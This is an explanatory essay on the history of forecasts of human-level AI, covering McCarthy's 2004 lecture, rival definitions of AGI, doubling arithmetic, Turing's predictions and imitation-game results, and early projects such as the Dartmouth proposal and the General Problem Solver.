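# Forecasts of Human-Level AI from Turing's 1947 Lecture to Kurzweil's Doubling Claims

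## The three claims and the terms needed to test them

Human-level artificial intelligence means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a human can do. Researchers have been forecasting its arrival for about as long as electronic computers have existed. Some have given dates or odds. A few, including the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, based their reasoning on the steady exponential improvement of computing hardware. Others, including the computer scientist John McCarthy, thought that nobody could know the date. McCarthy summarized much of the dispute in a few lines of a lecture he gave at Stanford University on 23 March 2004.

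McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop. Sinderson (2004), in *Towards Human-level AI*, forwarded Stanford's announcement of the lecture to a mailing list. The announcement's biography of McCarthy lists the programming language Lisp, fifteen years as director of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the 1971 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. According to the biography, human-level AI had always been his main goal.

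McCarthy (2004) made three historical claims in his slides. The first is that the early researchers, probably beginning with Alan Turing in 1947, were all aiming at human-level intelligence. The second is that industrial AI, which aimed lower, only appeared in the 1970s. The third is that there is no "Moore's law" for AI. McCarthy wrote that Kurzweil "seems to say AI performance doubles every two years" and answered only "No."

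McCarthy wrote only that Kurzweil "seems to say" this and quoted nothing from him, so whether Kurzweil made the claim is a separate question from whether it is true. Kurzweil's figures often concern hardware. For example, he told an interviewer for the Computer History Museum (2013) that computers would be a billion times more powerful in 25 years. McCarthy could be right about AI performance without addressing that claim.

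On timing he wrote, "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He had already given that range in the 1970s. Read literally, it runs from 2009 to 2504, so it is almost impossible to prove wrong. His reason, that the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas, is more informative than his dates. McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that most AI researchers agreed, and that nobody could therefore predict the date.

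The slides also contain a bolder forecast. McCarthy asked whether more of the same would produce human-level AI, meaning the next factor of 1,000 in computer speed, more axioms for Cyc (a hand-built store of common-sense facts) or bigger neural nets. He again answered "No", and this time he could turn out to be wrong. Researchers still disagree. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, covers an October 2026 poll in which Cybernews asked 103 researchers a similar question. Of these, 52.4% thought human-level AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be.

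### What would count as human level

In 2007, McCarthy briefly defined human-level AI as programs that can solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans. He had a demanding standard in mind. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he described people as living in a "common sense informatic situation", where the known facts are incomplete and nothing determines in advance which facts will matter.

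McCarthy's example was an exam question that asks for the height of a building, given a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer and time the fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. Nobody could write down beforehand all the knowledge needed to grade such replies. He thought almost all AI programs instead worked in a "bounded" situation, where a person had already decided what to take into account. A program that works inside such a boundary is narrow AI, however well it performs. He complained that many people had redefined the field to leave the rest of the job to humans.

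Surveys of AI forecasts need an event that respondents can date. The usual one is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but its definition varies between surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defines it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The definition in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) requires unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that could do 60% of professions as well as the average practitioner would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second. If such a machine appeared in the year by which someone had forecast HLMI, the forecast would be right under the first definition and wrong under the second.

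Even wordings that look equivalent produce very different dates. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outdo humans at every *task* and others when machines would outdo them at every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close together, and the surveyors could not say why they were 69 years apart. They suggested that people might picture physical work when they think of occupations, or that it might matter that the occupation question followed several others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some respondents may also have expected a major disruption to science, which only the task question told them to rule out.

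The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations persisted in the next survey in the series, which was answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports forecasts of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

Human-level AI is now generally called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and there is no agreed test for it. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the standard as the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Using the kinds of test that psychologists give to people, they found the AI of 2025 narrower than such an adult overall but far better at some specific tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) uses a different standard, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A machine could meet one standard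 well before the other.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools, and because humans are not general in any formal sense. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) includes a table of rival definitions, one of them from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who described a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do. The paper objects that "cognitive" seems to leave out physical tasks such as walking.

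The choice of definition can change whether the same systems count as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested one claim against six families of definition: that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed on Google DeepMind's ladder of capability levels, on psychological test profiles, and on definitions that measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing labour, and the sixth position rejects yes-or-no answers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts call for some caution.

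People would still disagree about AGI even if they shared a definition. Cybernews defined it for its 103 respondents as, roughly, a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, while 3.9% said that nobody can build it.

Vague concepts like human-level AI still allow some definite judgements. McCarthy, writing about common sense, pointed out that no one can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, yet Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay certainly climbed it in 1953. Similarly, a forecast of human-level AI by 1985 failed on any definition that anyone has seriously proposed. A forecast of AGI by 2026 is much harder to score, because the systems of 2026 meet some definitions but not others.

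### What doubles, and how fast

A quantity that grows exponentially takes the same time to double however large it already is. If T is the doubling time and N(0) the starting amount, then after a time t the amount is

N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/T).

Over the 22 years from McCarthy's lecture to 2026, a two-year doubling time gives 11 doublings, which multiply the quantity by 2^11 = 2,048. A one-year doubling time gives 22 doublings, which multiply it by 2^22, or about 4.2 million. Halving the doubling time, T, squares the growth factor, so a forecaster who is vague about T has said very little about how much the quantity will grow.

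The formula can also be reversed to find the number of doublings in a given increase. Kurzweil's factor of a billion in 25 years takes about thirty doublings, or one every ten months. McCarthy's "next factor of 1,000 in computer speed" takes about ten, so at one doubling every two years it would have arrived around 2024.

Moore's law, the model for these doubling claims, describes the number of components on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components (mostly transistors) that manufacturers could most economically put on one chip had been doubling every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching about 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. The often-quoted figure of eighteen months comes from neither paper. Moore was describing an industrial trend, with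 no physical law behind it. Computers also became faster and cheaper as the number of components rose, but speed and price have to be measured separately, and none of these three quantities is a measure of intelligence.

"AI is doubling" can therefore refer to three different quantities. The first is inputs, mainly how much computation a dollar buys. The second is efficiency, meaning how little computation a program needs to reach a fixed result. The third is output, meaning what the system can do, which is what McCarthy's "No" was about.

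In 2007 he also wrote that he thought the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough for intelligence, if people had known how to program them. On that view, inputs were never the obstacle. He wrote that chess programs had reached grandmaster level by substituting large amounts of computation for understanding, and that better-understood mechanisms would one day give human-level chess with far less computation. That would be a gain in efficiency alone, because the standard of chess would stay the same.

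Gains in inputs and in efficiency multiply. Suppose the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, and the computation a task requires halves every two years. Over 22 years, each trend contributes a factor of 2,048, and together they give a factor of about 4.2 million, the same as doubling every year. Output could still follow almost any path. If a chess program gained the same number of rating points with each doubling of its computation, its rating would rise linearly while its computation grew exponentially. Another skill might not appear until computation passed some threshold, and then appear quickly.

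Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. But the answers were similar enough across the inputs that Grace and colleagues took them as evidence against the common view that cheaper computing is the main cause of progress. They also suspected that some people had misread the question, because so many answered 0% or 100%. The results are informed opinions about what causes progress and fall far short of measuring it.

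Output must also be measured on a ratio scale, one with a true zero, for "twice as much" to have a meaning. Dollars and hours are ratio scales, but chess ratings are not, because only the differences between them matter. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave the predicted results unchanged, but a player whose rating was double a rival's would no longer have double. Percentage scores on a test have a true zero but also a ceiling, so a system at 60% cannot double its score. The claim that "AI performance doubles every two years" is too vague to be false until someone names a scale. One candidate is the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured in hours of skilled human work.

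### What evidence can test each claim

The best evidence of what the early researchers were aiming at is what they wrote and said at the time, in lectures, papers and funding proposals. McCarthy hedged his claim about Turing ("probably first" in 2004, "may have been the first" in 2007) but not his claim about the rest. One clear counterexample would refute what he wrote about "all the early workers", but not the weaker claim that most of them aimed at human level.

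Later recollections are weaker evidence. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Moravec was describing someone else's hopes 25 years later. McCarthy's own lecture has a similar problem, since he was looking back half a century at a field he had helped to found and whose later direction he disliked.

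The relevant records for industrial AI in the 1970s are when systems went into use, who paid for them and what their builders claimed. McCarthy added the opinion that not much of the research aimed at short-term payoff was on any path to human-level AI. Records from the 1970s can't settle that, because it depends on what the path turns out to be. In the abstract of another talk, *The Logical Road to Human Level AI*, McCarthy (2005) proposed judging basic research by whether it advances the goal of human-level AI, which also can't be judged until the path is known.

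Testing the doubling claim requires measurements of output, on a ratio scale, over enough years to tell an exponential from other rising curves. Even a long, regular record of falling hardware prices cannot substitute for these measurements.

Dated predictions are the easiest to score, provided that the date has passed and the forecaster said what would count as success. Surveys are useful evidence of what researchers expect, but a large sample does not make those expectations accurate. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that their 2,778 respondents were experts in AI research, not in forecasting it.

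## Turing's statements from 1947 to 1952 and how they have fared

McCarthy dated the search for human-level AI to a 1947 lecture by Alan Turing, the English mathematician who in 1936 had described a single machine that could carry out any rote calculation, given the right instructions. By 1947 Turing was designing a real one, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), at the National Physical Laboratory in London. He wrote and spoke about machine intelligence repeatedly over the next five years but predicted no date for it until 1950.

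### The 1947 lecture and the 1948 report

Turing's *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (Turing, 1947), given to the London Mathematical Society, was mostly about engineering. About a quarter of the full text, printed in *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004), concerns computer memory. Turing expected the ACE's main store to hold about 200,000 binary digits, which he compared with the memory of a minnow. He estimated the human brain's memory at around ten billion digits. He thought a few million might be enough for real progress on machine intelligence, especially in a limited field such as chess.

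Turing wanted a machine that could learn from experience. The ACE was to keep its instructions in the same memory as its data, so it could alter them as it ran. He imagined a machine that changed its original instructions beyond recognition and still did useful work, perhaps more efficiently than before. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from a master but added much more through his own work, and he felt that people would then have to call it intelligent.

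He also answered an objection from mathematical logic. For some logical systems, no machine can sort every provable formula from every unprovable one, so a machine built for the job must sometimes fail to answer. The objection was that a human mathematician would look for new methods and eventually reach a decision. Turing replied that the mathematician would make blunders along the way, which people would forgive, and that "fair play" meant allowing the machine its blunders too. The theorems limit only machines that never make mistakes, and he saw no reason why an intelligent machine should be infallible. He also thought it unfair to expect much originality from a machine that had not had a mathematician's long training.

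Turing made some predictions in the lecture, all without dates. He expected large-scale calculation by hand to die out and people to operate distant computers by telephone line, and both happened. He thought it would probably be quite easy to write instructions that let the ACE beat an average chess player, though he did not think such a win would be very significant. He also expected computers to take over the work of their programmers, who might defend their jobs with "well chosen gibberish".

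In the summer of 1948 Turing wrote *Intelligent Machinery*, a report on his research during a year's leave. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, called it a "schoolboy's essay", and Turing never published it. Copeland calls the report the first manifesto of AI. Turing wrote that one way to build a thinking machine would be to replace every part of a man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. He thought this was probably the "sure" way but far too slow, and the machine would have to roam the countryside to learn, at some danger to the public. He preferred to build a brain with little or no body and try it on games, languages, cryptography and mathematics.

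Turing modelled his learning machines on the cortex of an infant, which he took to be largely unorganised until training gave it a purpose. One of his designs learned from two signals, pleasure and pain. When the machine had no instruction for a situation, it chose an action at random and recorded the choice tentatively. Pleasure made the tentative entries permanent, and pain cancelled them. On paper, Turing trained a machine like this, with some extra memory, into a general-purpose computer. He admitted that his method was disappointingly unlike how people teach children.

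The report ends with an early version of the imitation game. A poor chess player plays against either another poor player or a human operator following written rules in a separate room, and may find it difficult to tell which. Turing had tried something like this himself. He again gave no date for an intelligent machine. He did write that "fully disciplined" machines would be available within months or years, but he meant ordinary general-purpose computers.

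### The forecast of 1950

Turing finally named a date in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), published in the philosophy journal *Mind*. The paper dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. Originally, a man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who must tell them apart. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, the machine's human rival is a man, and Copeland thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted the machine to pass specifically as a woman.

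Turing believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits to play the imitation game well. He meant that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning.

Turing offered the 30% figure only as a prediction of how well machines would play by about 2000, though people often treat it as his pass mark. His standard for the game was a comparison with the version played by a man and a woman. Copeland therefore regards that version as part of the scoring procedure, although many readers have taken it for a confusing introduction.

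Turing also predicted in the same paragraph that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He was wrong, at least about people who studied the question. In 2004 Copeland still described a raging debate over whether Turing's test was any good.

Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views, and he spent nearly half of the article rebutting objections. His few positive arguments for the fifty-year forecast concerned storage and labour. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the lower end and supposed that only a small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking, so he would have been surprised if the game needed more than 10^9, about half his figure of 2 × 10^9 for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Engineers could already provide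 about 10^7, so they had fifty years to increase storage a hundredfold, and he thought computers were probably fast enough already.

Computer memory reached the size Turing forecast more or less on time. His figure of 10^9 binary digits is 125 megabytes, about as much memory as a good home computer had in 2000. He had expected programming to be the main difficulty.

### Sixty programmers for fifty years

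Turing reckoned that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at his rate would write 60,000 digits a day, and if they worked every day for fifty years the total would be

1,000 × 60 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9,

which is enough to fill the store. With 300 working days a year it would be 0.9 × 10^9. Either way, the programmers could make no mistakes, and Turing added the condition that nothing went into the wastepaper basket. Some later accounts date this estimate to 1948, but it is not in *Intelligent Machinery*.

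Turing did the sum partly to show that programmers needed a quicker method. He suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that programmers would not have much to write. They would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. The process resembled evolution, but an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness would not have to wait for a lucky mutation. Rewards and punishments alone would convey too little information, so the teacher would also need to give the machine instructions in some language. Turing expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the machine.

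Much of this has held up well. The programs that have since played the imitation game best are large language models, which acquire most of their abilities through training on text, and their developers only partly understand how they work. Turing's numerical estimates have held up less well. He assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Meta trained Llama 3.1, one of the successful models, on some 15 trillion words and pieces of words, more than a person could hear in a thousand lifetimes. Its largest version contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 binary digits each take up about 6.5 × 10^12 digits, roughly 6,500 times the storage in Turing's forecast.

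### The broadcasts of 1951 and 1952

Turing's first radio talk on the subject, "Can Digital Computers Think?", aired on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. It was the third of five talks by British computing pioneers. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) is based on the surviving transcripts. Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, had opened the series by warning listeners not to conclude that computers think. He argued that even when a program modifies its own instructions, a programmer must work out every modification beforehand, and the machine follows the plan "literally and blindly".

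Turing told his listeners that by the end of the twentieth century it would probably be possible to program a machine so that people would find it extremely difficult to guess whether a man or the machine was answering their typed questions. He was much vaguer about when machines might surpass people, saying that this danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

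Eight months later, he gave a date that seems to contradict his forecasts for the year 2000. On 14 January 1952 the BBC broadcast a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes the discussion in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Newman asked when a machine would stand any chance with "no questions barred". Turing answered "at least 100 years", which means 2052 at the earliest.

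Proudfoot, following Copeland, concludes that Turing never predicted that a machine would pass his test around the beginning of this century. This makes sense if Newman was asking about a machine that could hold its own against a person under any questioning, since fooling three average interrogators in ten for five minutes is much easier. The interrogator of 1950 was also free to ask about almost anything, so the phrase "no questions barred" cannot explain the gap by itself. The two tests must differ in how long and how skilfully the interrogator probes, and in how often the machine has to succeed.

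Turing probably chose the 1952 figure deliberately. The four speakers were reading from scripts, and IEEE Spectrum reports that he had made the most changes to his. His 1951 forecast is harder to reconcile with that figure than the one in *Mind*. If people would find it "extremely difficult" to spot the machine by 2000, the machine should have had at least some chance under free questioning. Perhaps Turing had an ordinary questioner in mind in 1951 and a determined one in 1952, or perhaps he had become more cautious.

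### Experiments with the imitation game

The earliest claim of success came from Anthony Oettinger at Cambridge, who wrote a program in 1951 that simulated a shopper among eight shops. It searched the shops at random for the item it was sent to buy, remembered some of what each one stocked, and went straight to the right shop the next time. Copeland relates that Oettinger said the program could play the imitation game successfully if the interrogator asked only which shop sold a given article. Newman's phrase matters because the game is easy under such a restriction.

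Without it, no program is known to have reached Turing's 30% by 2000. In 2008 a program called Elbot came close by deceiving three of the twelve judges in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test.

In June 2014 the University of Reading ran a contest at the Royal Society in London and announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Thirty judges each held five-minute typed conversations with a human and a program at the same time. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, and ten of the judges thought it was human.

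Critics objected that this persona excused bad English and gaps in knowledge. But Turing had said in 1952 that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks", and Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum, takes these to include posing as a foreigner. She still denies that Goostman passed. A better objection is that fooling a third of the judges was never Turing's standard for passing.

Goostman's score nominally met the 1950 forecast, fourteen years late, but it is weak evidence. With only thirty judges, ten successes are compatible with a true rate between about 17% and 53%. Goostman was also the best of five programs in the contest, so luck may well have helped.

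Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, reported a much larger experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their 284 participants were undergraduates and people they recruited online. In each of just over a thousand games, an interrogator exchanged messages with a human and a machine for up to five minutes and then decided which was the human. Jones and Bergen instructed some of the models to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s program that uses simple hand-written rules to turn people's statements into questions.

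| Machine | Interrogators chose it as the human | Interrogators identified it correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Turing's forecast allowed interrogators to be right up to 70% of the time, so a program had to fool them at least 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 and Llama exceeded this even without a persona, while ELIZA and GPT-4o fell short. ELIZA got most of the way to 30% with no understanding of the conversation, which suggests that the forecast was modest and that many of the interrogators were not very demanding.

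The title of Jones and Bergen's paper refers to a higher standard. If interrogators cannot tell the human from the machine, they should choose the machine as the human half the time. Llama with the persona was close to this, and GPT-4.5 with the persona was well above it. Strictly speaking, a score of 73% means that GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from the human participants, but the difference usually led interrogators to the wrong answer. The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score, so the people who wrote the persona deserve some of the credit. Jones and Bergen did not run Turing's original game with a man and a woman, so their results cannot show whether the models did as well as a man pretending to be a woman.

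Turing's 1950 forecast has therefore come true about a quarter of a century late, if one ignores the limit on storage. Whether "at least 100 years" was too pessimistic depends on what Newman's question meant. If he meant only that interrogators could ask whatever they liked, as they could in 2025, machines succeeded some 27 years before Turing's earliest date. If he meant prolonged questioning by someone determined to expose the machine, five-minute games can't show whether Turing was too pessimistic. Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test, for instance, provides for interviews lasting hours.

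Success at the game would not necessarily be human-level AI either. McCarthy and Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, objected that a machine could in principle win by looking up its replies in a table of every possible conversation of a given length. Copeland points out that such a table would be astronomically large but finite. In the 1952 broadcast, Turing and Newman had dismissed searches of this kind because they might take "thousands of millions of years". This is a good reason to think that nobody will build such a machine, but McCarthy and Shannon could reply that it would still win without thinking, so thinking cannot consist of winning. This would not have troubled Turing, because he told his listeners that he did not want to define thinking.

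### Whether Turing was first

McCarthy's date of 1947 is a little late for the start of Turing's interest in machine intelligence. *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, by Copeland and Proudfoot, records in its timeline that Turing suggested computers would "play very good chess" in his design for the ACE, written at the end of 1945. In the same passage he made a broader claim, that a machine might display intelligence if people accepted occasional serious mistakes. This was an early form of his plea for fair play. In about 1946 he told the psychiatrist Ross Ashby that he was more interested in using the ACE to model the action of the brain than in its practical applications.

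In his 1947 lecture, Turing asked how far a computer could in principle simulate human activities, and he wanted a machine that could learn as a pupil does. He did not yet state outright the goal of a machine with the full range of human abilities. He put it most plainly in 1950, when he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", though he gave no date.

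Several other people were working on related ideas in the 1940s. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of networks of nerve cells in 1943, before Turing's earliest surviving writing on machine intelligence. But they were trying to explain the brain, and Copeland quotes McCulloch's later remark that Turing's 1936 paper had set them on the right track. In Germany, Konrad Zuse worked out chess-playing procedures in a programming notation he had devised by 1945. Turing mentioned in his 1947 lecture that Shannon had won chess games by following fixed rules.

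None of these projects had an aim as broad as Turing's, so McCarthy's "probably first" is reasonable. Copeland's narrower claim, that the 1947 lecture is the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence, is easier to check. He made the claim partly to correct the usual account, which dates the field from McCarthy's 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College.

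## What the first AI researchers said they were trying to build

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop wrote down their plans a year beforehand, so those plans are a good first test of McCarthy's claim that "all the early workers in AI took human level as the goal". Missing their own deadlines would not show that the early researchers lacked this goal, because people can sincerely hold a goal and still badly misjudge how long it will take.

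### The Dartmouth proposal

Four people signed the proposal in August 1955. McCarthy was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth. Marvin Minsky, at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve cells. Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM, and Claude Shannon worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support ten researchers for two months.

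In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) based their project on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". They hoped to make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

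If the conjecture is true, machines can in principle reproduce every part of human intelligence. But it is only a claim about what is possible, and someone can believe it while working towards something much less ambitious. It also applies to each feature of intelligence separately. Even with separate programs for language, abstraction and invention, someone would still have to work out how to combine them into a machine with a person's range of abilities.

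The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in a 2018 essay, noted that the proposal contains "No description of what human intelligence is" and no argument about whether machines can have it. Brooks still thinks that human-level intelligence was clearly the inspiration. The plans that each of the four attached to the proposal give him some support:

- Rochester wanted a machine that would show originality in solving problems. He had worked on this on and off for about five years, and he planned to start with a limited class of problems.
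- Minsky wanted a machine that would build an abstract model of its surroundings and try out solutions inside the model before acting. He thought its behaviour would then seem rather "imaginative".
- McCarthy planned to study how language helps people think. People can argue concisely in English, with the help of some informal mathematics, and can refer to themselves in it. He thought that existing formal languages lacked these properties.
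- Shannon offered two topics. One was how to compute reliably with unreliable parts, which is an engineering problem with no particular connection to human ability. The other was to build simple brain models for simple environments and work up by easy stages towards proving theorems, writing music and playing chess.

McCarthy (1987) recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that he chose the name "artificial intelligence" for the workshop because he wanted to declare the goal openly, or "nail the flag to the mast". He was reacting to a collection of papers he had been editing with Shannon. Shannon had insisted on a modest title, *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian.

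McCarthy wrote this from memory, and he warned that the subject needed a historian. He remembered asking the foundation for $15,000, but the proposal's budget totals $13,500. He also credited Turing's 1950 paper with first proposing the use of computers for AI and did not mention the 1947 lecture, which he later said came first. His recollections are useful evidence of his own motives but weaker evidence of everyone else's.

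### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth for only a few days in 1956, but they were further along than the organisers. They and the programmer Cliff Shaw already had results from the Logic Theory Machine, a program that proved theorems. In 1957 the three began work on a successor with a more ambitious name, the General Problem Solver (GPS).

Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to separate the method of solving problems from the facts about any particular problem. A user gave GPS a starting state, a goal, a set of operators that could change one state into another, and a table showing which operators reduced which kinds of difference. GPS compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference, looked up an operator that might reduce it, applied the operator, and then compared again. One of their examples was to turn the logical expression "R and (if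 not P then Q)" into the equivalent expression "(Q or P) and R".

| Current expression | Difference from the goal | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P then Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swap the two sides of the "and" |
| (if not P then Q) and R | The goal has "or" in place of "if … then" | Rewrite "if not P then Q" as "P or Q" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of the "or" |
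| (Q or P) and R | None | Stop |

When the right operator did not fit the current state, GPS set a subgoal of changing the state until the operator fit. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrated this with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the current state and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car won't start without a new battery. Getting a battery becomes the subgoal, which leads to the repair shop, and so on.

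The method works on any problem that someone can put into this form, and GPS eventually solved several kinds of puzzle as well as problems in logic. However, a person had to supply the states, operators and differences every time. McCarthy credited Newell and Simon with making the first start on programming computers for general intelligence. He thought they were over-optimistic because they had too narrow an idea of what it required, namely transforming one expression into another by permitted steps. That idea leaves out problems like the one given to the student with the barometer, which come with no list of permitted steps.

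The General Problem Solver (GPS) fell far short of its designers' aims, but it is strong evidence of what those aims were. Newell and Simon compared its steps with what students said aloud while solving logic problems, because they wanted a theory of human thinking as well as a capable machine. In a 1957 talk, Simon expected the range of problems that machines could handle to grow until it matched that of the human mind. Their goal was ambitious even though, for some years, they avoided McCarthy's term "artificial intelligence" and gave their work the more modest name "complex information processing".

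### Programs with common sense

McCarthy stated his own goal much more plainly after Dartmouth than in the proposal. In *Programs with Common Sense*, which he presented at a 1958 conference in Teddington, England, and published in 1959, he wrote that the ultimate objective was programs that "learn from their experience as effectively as humans do". He added that people might not realise how far away this was.

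McCarthy's example was the checkers program of Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer. It improved with experience by adjusting the weights it gave to features of a position and by avoiding moves that had lost earlier games. But Samuel had anticipated these kinds of improvement. According to McCarthy, no existing or proposed program could discover an abstract principle of the game for itself.

McCarthy listed five things a system would need to develop "intelligence of human order". It had to be able to represent any behaviour, express interesting changes in behaviour simply, improve nearly everything about itself (including its way of improving), recognise partial success, and build reusable subroutines. He concentrated on the second requirement. He argued that a program can't learn something unless it is capable of being told it, so he proposed an "advice taker", which people would instruct by stating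 facts.

In one example, a person sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The advice taker is given these facts: the desk and the car are at home, home and the airport are in the same county, and a person can walk around at home and drive around the county. It deduces that walking would get the person to the car and that driving from there would get them to the airport, then joins the two steps into a plan. The last line of the deduction is an instruction to walk to the car, which the program carries out.

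The deduction needs 17 premises, and a programmer who picked them by hand would have done much of the program's work in advance. McCarthy therefore required that every premise, apart from the goal and the person's present location, be something that a machine as competent as a human at finding its way around would already have in its memory. He could only partly explain how the program would select the right 17 from everything else in its memory.

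The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told the conference that McCarthy's paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". One of his objections was to the word "at". McCarthy's premises put the person at the desk and the desk at home, and a general rule let the program conclude that the person was at home. But if "at" means "right next to", as it seems to for the desk, the same rule would soon put everything next to everything else. The criticism was fair and shows how hard it is to write down even a small piece of common sense, but it does not cast doubt on McCarthy's aim. He had not yet begun to program the advice taker, and almost forty years later he wrote that nobody had managed to begin stating its problem-solving advice in the way he had proposed.

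### Chess as a stand-in for intelligence

Much early work looked narrower than this, especially the work on games, but chess programmers often had a broader reason for choosing chess. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled in a 1983 book that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed great chess held the key to human intellectual behaviour in general (quoted in Muehlhauser's 2016 review of early forecasts, written for Open Philanthropy). Newell, Shaw and Simon had written in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

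Researchers reasoned that a few principles underlie all intelligent behaviour, so they might as well look for them in domains where the rules are simple and the results easy to judge. McCarthy compared such domains to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists study to learn about heredity in general. Turing had been more cautious in 1947, saying that beating an average chess player would not be very significant.

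A program may play chess well for reasons that have nothing to do with other kinds of thinking. Feigenbaum and McCorduck noted that some brilliant players are otherwise unexceptional and some brilliant people play mediocre chess. Programs did use a few human shortcuts. In *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy told Nilsson that if a move would let the opponent take your queen, you can normally reject it without considering the opponent's other replies. But programmers relied mostly on speed. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined some 200 million positions a second and could only play chess.

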